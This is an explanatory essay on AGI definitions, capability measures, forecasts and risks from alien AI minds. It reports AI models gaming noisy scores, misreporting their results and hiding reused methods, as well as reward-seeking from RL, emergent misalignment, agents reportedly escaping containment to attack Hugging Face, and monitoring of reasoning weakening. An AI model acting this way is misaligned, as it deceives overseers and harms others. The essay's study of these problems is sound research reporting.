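Even if machine abilities do add up, they do so unevenly. One common explanation is that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer. This fits Epoch AI's office tests fairly well, in which Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at ones that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it designed a graphic in Epoch's style, but it crammed in far too much information.

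A score alone isn't enough, however. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at records for seven problems in making algorithms more efficient, including file compression, a chess program and the training of small networks. Progress on all of these is easy to measure. In August, METR found no clear acceleration on any of them, although discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities had sped up. (One of the seven was the multiplication of large grids of numbers, where OpenAI announced a faster method two months later.)

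Uneven training data is another likely cause, and a lack of continual learning is a third. An experiment with the board game *Earthborne Rangers* helps to tell them apart. The game is obscure, so models have probably seen little about it. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the opening part up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

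None of the models improved in July. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to "fatigue", the game's version of damage, while random play loses 3.5 cards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and kept making the same mistakes. They also tried very few of the possible starting decks, though they had 24 practice games to experiment with.

Epoch AI gave the models a good strategy guide, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21. (A more detailed guide later helped more.) If the models' only problem had been learning from their own games, the guide should have fixed it. So they also had trouble applying advice in an unfamiliar game, which points to their training data. Epoch AI thinks companies could probably fix this with focused training but haven't made it a priority.

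The result didn't last long. In October, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This gives some support to Greg Brockman's view that a scratchpad can substitute for much of continual learning. But the evidence comes from one card game, and playing it ten times requires much less memory than a year in a job.

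Other researchers think AI's abilities look jagged partly because they are measured against human abilities. Human abilities would look jagged too if machines were the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Walking feels easy to people because the ability evolved over a very long time.

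The shape of a profile does depend on the comparison, and no profile would look smooth under every comparison. But the gaps still matter, because a research assistant who mistakes a faulty setup for a discovery causes the same trouble whichever comparison is used.

### Inventing a training method

Open-ended research is a good test of whether narrow skills add up to general ability, because models can already do many of its parts, such as writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can combine these skills to invent something.

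Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their improvements with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Both models had finished their training without seeing the paper that introduced SDPO.

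Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that came from rerunning the same experiment, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were. In mathematics, a proof checker would have caught a false claim immediately. The score in these experiments was noisy and slow to produce, and the models learned to game it instead of finding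 a better idea.

Besides lacking new ideas, models that can write code and run experiments had trouble turning a known idea into a working result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both appeared to have memorised details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, though its output didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after some bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but its result still fell short of the published score.

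An important limit of the test is that Epoch compared the models with one published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and those failures are rarely published. A fairer comparison would give the same task and the same 3,000 hours to several researchers who had never seen SDPO, and some of them might not reach 15% either. But they would probably report falling short more honestly than the models did, and Owen and Bye think a person will have to check every result until models report theirs more honestly.

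## How far away the target is, and how forecasts depend on its definition

To forecast when AGI will arrive, you need a measure of machine progress and a threshold on that measure that counts as AGI. The threshold matters at least as much as how fast the measure is rising, but forecasters argue mostly about the speed, and most methods simply assume a threshold.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

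The economist Robin Hanson thought that researchers know more about the past of their own subfield than about the future of AI as a whole. Starting in 2012, he asked experienced researchers he met how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, and hardly anyone had noticed any acceleration. He concluded that, at that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total.

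If a researcher says that a subfield has come 10% of the way to human level in the past 20 years, a constant rate of half a percentage point a year means the remaining 90% will take another 180 years. If progress instead doubles each decade, the past two decades contributed 3.3 and 6.7 points and the next three will add 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3, so the subfield reaches human level in just under 30 years. The same answer therefore gives dates about 150 years apart. An answer of 5% would lengthen the wait to 380 years at a constant rate, but only to about 39 years with doubling.

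So the assumption about acceleration matters far more than the percentage. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to machine-learning researchers, and also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 67% said the second half and 10% said the first. But the median career was only six years long, so a typical respondent was comparing two periods of about three years.

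Hanson's constant rate has not held up well. It implies that a typical subfield gained another 3.5 to 7 percentage points between 2012 and 2026, which seems implausibly low for translation, programming or mathematics. The rate may be more accurate for robots that handle objects.

A more basic problem is that "10% of the way" has no clear meaning unless the whole distance is known, so a researcher who gives a percentage has already assumed what is left to do. Even if every subfield reached human level, someone would still have to decide how to combine them, which raises the averaging problem again.

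### A common factor across benchmarks

Benchmark scores don't rely on people's impressions. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number might summarise how capable a model is. David Ilić found strong evidence for this in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), where one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores of 1,232 models. But in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

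A common factor doesn't have to be anything like general intelligence, since bigger training runs may improve everything. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together among pupils aged five to eighteen, so they would share a strong common factor that is mostly age.

The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to the factor, even if the ability is important for AGI.

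### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a common factor into a scale. Because benchmarks saturate and nobody ran the oldest models on the newest ones, few benchmarks allow a direct comparison between old and new models. Anson Ho and colleagues described a way to join them in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

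1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose α is 0.1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 140 would score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. We can work out how far apart the benchmarks are from the scores of models tested on both. A newer model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50% must have a capability of 150, so it would score about 88% on the easy one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

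No number on this scale is defined as AGI, so a forecaster has to choose one. The two models at the top of the index in November were among those Hong found to fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

It is also unclear whether a ten-point gain means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A thermometer does, because one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but a benchmark can show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. If he is right, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" depend partly on the choice of scale. The ECI's equal steps come from the formula that Ho and colleagues chose.

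Forecasts based on computing power have the same difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* treats the growth of computing power as fairly predictable but concludes that exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands, the time a task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

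p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is down to 3.6 months. The working week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

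The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes.

The curve is this shallow partly because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR (2026) showed the effect with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper.

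A model with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week would have an 80% horizon of about four hours if the two horizons still differ by a factor of about ten.

A 50% horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

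### From a time horizon to a date

The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

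However, equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could grow quickly over the easier range without the model becoming much more capable.

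People who extrapolated the trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the November result is a working week, it falls near the top of her range, though it was measured on a revised set of tasks.

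To get a date for AGI, someone still has to pick the horizon that counts. Suppose it is a working year, or 2,000 hours. These are the results for a model that starts from a 40-hour horizon at 50% success and four hours at 80%:

| Requirement | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year at 50% success | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| One working year at 80% success | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

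The data give no reason to choose a working year as the threshold rather than a month or a decade. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, needed such a threshold for its "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one. At the current doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

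### How the wording of a survey moves the date

Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

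An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. The order of the questions is a likelier cause than economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues suggest full automation also requires. Both versions of the question told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. Before answering the occupation version, people considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind.

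Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition is fixed, forecasts can shift by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question is framed. For instance, people give later dates when asked how likely the event is by a certain year than when asked in which year it becomes 50% likely.

The 2023 answers are also old. Respondents had not yet seen models that reason at length or work as agents, and their date for "every task" was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts using descriptions of whole scenarios instead of the term AGI. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

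### Resolution rules on forecasting platforms

A forecasting platform has to state in advance what will settle a question. Metaculus, one of the largest, has two well-known questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass four tests:

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
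| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

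These rules are much clearer than the word "AGI", but they test rather specific abilities. A system that could do every office job would still fail the stricter question if it couldn't build the car. A system that passed might also be a poor accountant. The result could also depend on whether anyone runs the required kind of Turing test.

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on these questions have gone from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. This is good evidence that forecasters expect AI to pass the listed tests soon, but weaker evidence about AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because none of the eight tests covers that definition.

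### Forecasts in late 2026

The most striking recent forecast is from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two targets beyond the Automated Coder. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. These are some of the main forecasts, with what each one is about:

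| Source | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (asked in 2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues (asked in 2023) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Sarma and colleagues, on prediction markets and computing-power models (early 2026) | AGI, under varying definitions | 2030s |
| Kokotajlo (early 2026) | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
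| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't need to practise law or teach children, so it could arrive without being an AGI under most definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would satisfy nearly all definitions, and is close to what other people call superintelligence. For the second to follow the first within months, automated research would have to produce broad ability that quickly. Both forecasts also assume that no one deliberately slows down much, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies to do so.

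Their biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

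They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure.

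The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. Keeping only the futures that match an estimate also assumes that the estimate is correct. If something seems to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case also rests partly on the claim in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has doubled since October 2025, so Lewis's worry about unequal steps applies here too.

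Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasts from before 2025 were much further off in the other direction, predicting progress that was too slow.

### Whether benchmark trends reach real work

The main objection is that all these trends describe tidy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the real horizons at 80% success are roughly 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

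The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of taking them from METR's measurements. He also responds to critics who point out that some of the tasks people give to AI are impossible. Impossible tasks matter a lot for the 80% horizon, because if one task in five were impossible at every length, even a perfect model could not exceed 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. The data also don't cover Anthropic, which may be ahead.

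METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

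These findings are stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than against the acceleration METR reported. A tool that fails often can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, so research could go twice as fast even with a short horizon at 80% success. An AI that replaced the researcher would also have to choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on judgement improving about as fast as coding did, and judgement is the ability that time horizons measure least well.

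## What AI minds outside the human range mean for risk

Dangerous abilities and human-level ability across the board could arrive years apart in a machine that is much better at some tasks than others. A forecast of AGI is therefore not necessarily a forecast of when AI will become dangerous, though people often treat it as one. If the machine's goals are also unlike a person's, what people know about supervising one another may not help much.

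### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested that researchers map the whole range of behaving systems, including animals, people and machines, and work out what each can do. He wanted this to replace arguments about where to draw the line between things with minds and things without, and he expected to find many boundaries.

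Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, turned this idea into a warning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that all of humanity would fit in one tiny circle on a map of possible minds, because people share nearly the same brain design. People notice their differences and overlook the mental machinery they share, so they tend to imagine it in other minds too. His example is old science-fiction magazine covers showing an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A creature that evolved separately would have no reason to find her attractive.

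In his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016), Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, placed minds on two axes, one for how human-like their behaviour is and one for how much capacity they have for consciousness. Machines might occupy parts of this space that no animal does. Some might behave so strangely that people couldn't tell what they were doing, or even recognise them as intelligent.

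A machine could be outside the human range in three ways:

- It could be stronger, doing what a capable person does but better, faster or in many copies at once.
- It could have a differently shaped set of abilities, far above people at some things and below them at others.
- It could have different motives, pursuing goals that no person would.

A machine could be stronger than people, have much more uneven abilities, or have different motives, and each difference calls for different precautions. An employer could manage a stronger but otherwise human-like machine much as they would a brilliant employee, with a trial period and more responsibility as it earned trust. If the machine's abilities were very uneven, good work on one task would be weak evidence about the next. A machine with different motives might behave well throughout the trial period and stop when nobody was checking. Today's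 models are already stronger than people in some fields and have very uneven abilities, so the main dispute is about motives.

### Whether intelligence limits what a machine can want

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

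The mathematics of AIXI fits the thesis well. AIXI learns and plans the same way whatever it is rewarded for, so changing the reward changes what it pursues without making it less capable.

Orthogonality alone doesn't imply danger. Bostrom adds that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. A machine calculating pi could find more digits if it had more computers, and would find no more if someone switched it off, so it could come into conflict with people without any malice towards them.

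One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom can reply that his definition of intelligence covers only the choice of means, so a machine could know every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine is supposed to overpower people because it has *general* intelligence, which ought to include the ability to reflect on goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of choosing means.

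The word "intelligence" does shift its meaning, but this affects the risk less than it seems to. People reflect on their goals all the time and often keep the selfish ones. Breaking into a computer network or deceiving an auditor doesn't require moral reflection.

Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A weak system can't pursue a goal too complex for it to represent, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for these exceptions.

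A more practical objection is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, while safety depends on which ones developers are likely to build. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the number of possible bad minds is no evidence of how often training produces one. For example, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters, and nearly all of them are gibberish, yet language models rarely write gibberish. Yudkowsky's map shows that a human-like mind isn't guaranteed, but estimating the odds requires looking at how developers train their systems.

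### How close current models stay to human thinking

Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which gives optimists a good reason to expect them to end up close to the human range. There is fairly direct evidence that models and people share concepts. For *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly showed models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million answers covering 1,854 objects and could explain the answers with 66 underlying dimensions, many with an obvious meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The models grouped objects much as people do.

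The resemblance is weaker for concepts that depend on having a body. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The two agreed fairly well on qualities such as emotion, less well on sensory qualities, and least on those related to movement. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, found that models sort things into broadly human categories but miss finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

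Models' mistakes can be stranger than their concepts. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that a reasoning model was more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep was added to it. Such a remark might also distract a student enough to lose a mark or two, but few teachers would think to test for it.

Even a model with very human concepts could have bad values, because the human writing it learns from includes bad characters. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. A likely explanation is that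 the model generalised in a human-like way, from flawed code to a familiar kind of character who secretly sabotages other people's work.

### What further training favours

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that machine intelligence comes from a process so different from the one behind human intelligence that developers can't assume it will follow human principles or generalise from them as a person would. One of the main methods of making a model safe draws on the good behaviour in its pretraining data. He warns that this behaviour may not survive enough later training on very hard objectives, because the model can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. The other main method, rewarding good behaviour directly, works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations.

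Researchers have begun to study which traits this later training spreads. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

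As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward, while a habit that works on all of them has 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances and the habit still has 1,000. Checking your work is one such habit, and working out what the grader rewards and providing it is another. Varying the training to make a model more general may therefore also make it more likely to aim at the reward instead of the task.

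The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and gave each one documents describing what its grader liked and what some other authority, such as its users, liked. The later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, later tried the same test with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though a result from one open model doesn't refute the original finding.

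Good traits can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. The open model GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas that the training hadn't covered, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

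On this evidence, current models have mostly human concepts, but what they pursue depends heavily on training that nobody fully understands. They may therefore fall outside the human range, even though they are not random samples from the space of possible minds.

### Danger without generality

A machine can be dangerous without strange motives or even general intelligence. As Pachocki puts it, AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed six abilities that would give a machine unusual power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A machine that excelled at two or three of these could do enormous damage even if it was very bad at other work, such as running a restaurant.

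Hacking is the clearest current case. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. But the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

These same models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If a company had promised to introduce strict safeguards once it built AGI, under most definitions it would not yet have had to do anything. *A Definition of AGI* rules out a system that scores zero for long-term memory storage, however well it breaks into networks. Getting better at hacking wouldn't raise the system's score, because hacking isn't one of the domains the paper scores.

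An AI system can therefore gain a dangerous ability before it reaches a threshold set at AGI. It might never reach that threshold if the definition of AGI includes something the developer has no reason to build, such as a robot that can assemble a model car.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. To act on that promise, someone would have to determine that a rival was close to AGI, and OpenAI's president now says that is for users to decide.

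### Why human experience can mislead

People predict each other's behaviour from small samples. If a colleague refuses to lie to a customer even when it would be profitable, you wouldn't expect them to burgle an office. A machine may not be consistent in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general alleges that hundreds of agents escaped containment and that the attack lasted over two days, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki writes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Testing only whether they manipulated people would therefore have given false reassurance.

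The fluency of language models makes this mistake easier to make. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared ChatGPT's arrival to that of a space alien who "could communicate with us in an eerily human way". People might be more careful about what they inferred from an actual alien's polite conversation.

Checking an AI system's work directly gets harder as the system improves, because people can't find errors in work they don't understand. Shah and colleagues, who assume that human ability is not a ceiling, expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap between the system and its overseer widens, especially when many copies of the system work quickly. They are particularly concerned about a system that confidently gives an answer it knows is wrong and can defend that answer against human scrutiny.

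Some researchers propose using AI to help people supervise other AI systems. This could work if checking an answer is easier than producing it, or if one system can point out another's errors in terms a person understands. But the checker might have the same blind spots as the system it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two independent checkers would be.

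OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards the results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers do have to supervise many of those messages.
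- Models are getting better at controlling what their reasoning contains.
- Better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning.

A person can also think without speaking, but people have a lifetime of practice at reading each other and less experience of reading Astra.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

One response is to base safety rules on specific dangerous abilities instead of on AGI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some developers specify such abilities in advance, along with the safeguards they would need if a model had them.

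A threshold works roughly like this:

1. The developer describes how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, and which ability they would need.
2. It designs a test for that ability. For a biological weapon, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.
3. It chooses a score that would count as a warning.
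4. If the model scores below it, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. If it scores above, the developer adds safeguards and has experts try to defeat them.

Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different views about AI's future can agree to such a rule, because it requires action only if the ability appears. Someone who thinks that AI will never help a novice build a weapon loses little by promising safeguards in case it does. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But Open Philanthropy concludes that tests of AI abilities aren't on track to be good enough for such rules to depend on.

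Thresholds have two weaknesses besides the quality of the tests. First, somebody has to think of a danger before setting a threshold for it, which is difficult if the machine's mix of abilities is unlike any human's. A list based on what criminals and spies already do could leave out something only a machine would attempt. Second, thresholds depend on what a model can do, so two models with the same score would get the same safeguards even if one was far more likely to misuse its abilities. Shah and colleagues partly address this by adding a second line of defence against models with bad goals, which is to restrict and monitor a model's access as they would an untrusted employee's.

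### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a broader kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman's reasoning fits the idea of alien minds, since they think even a perfectly aligned system could be a problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

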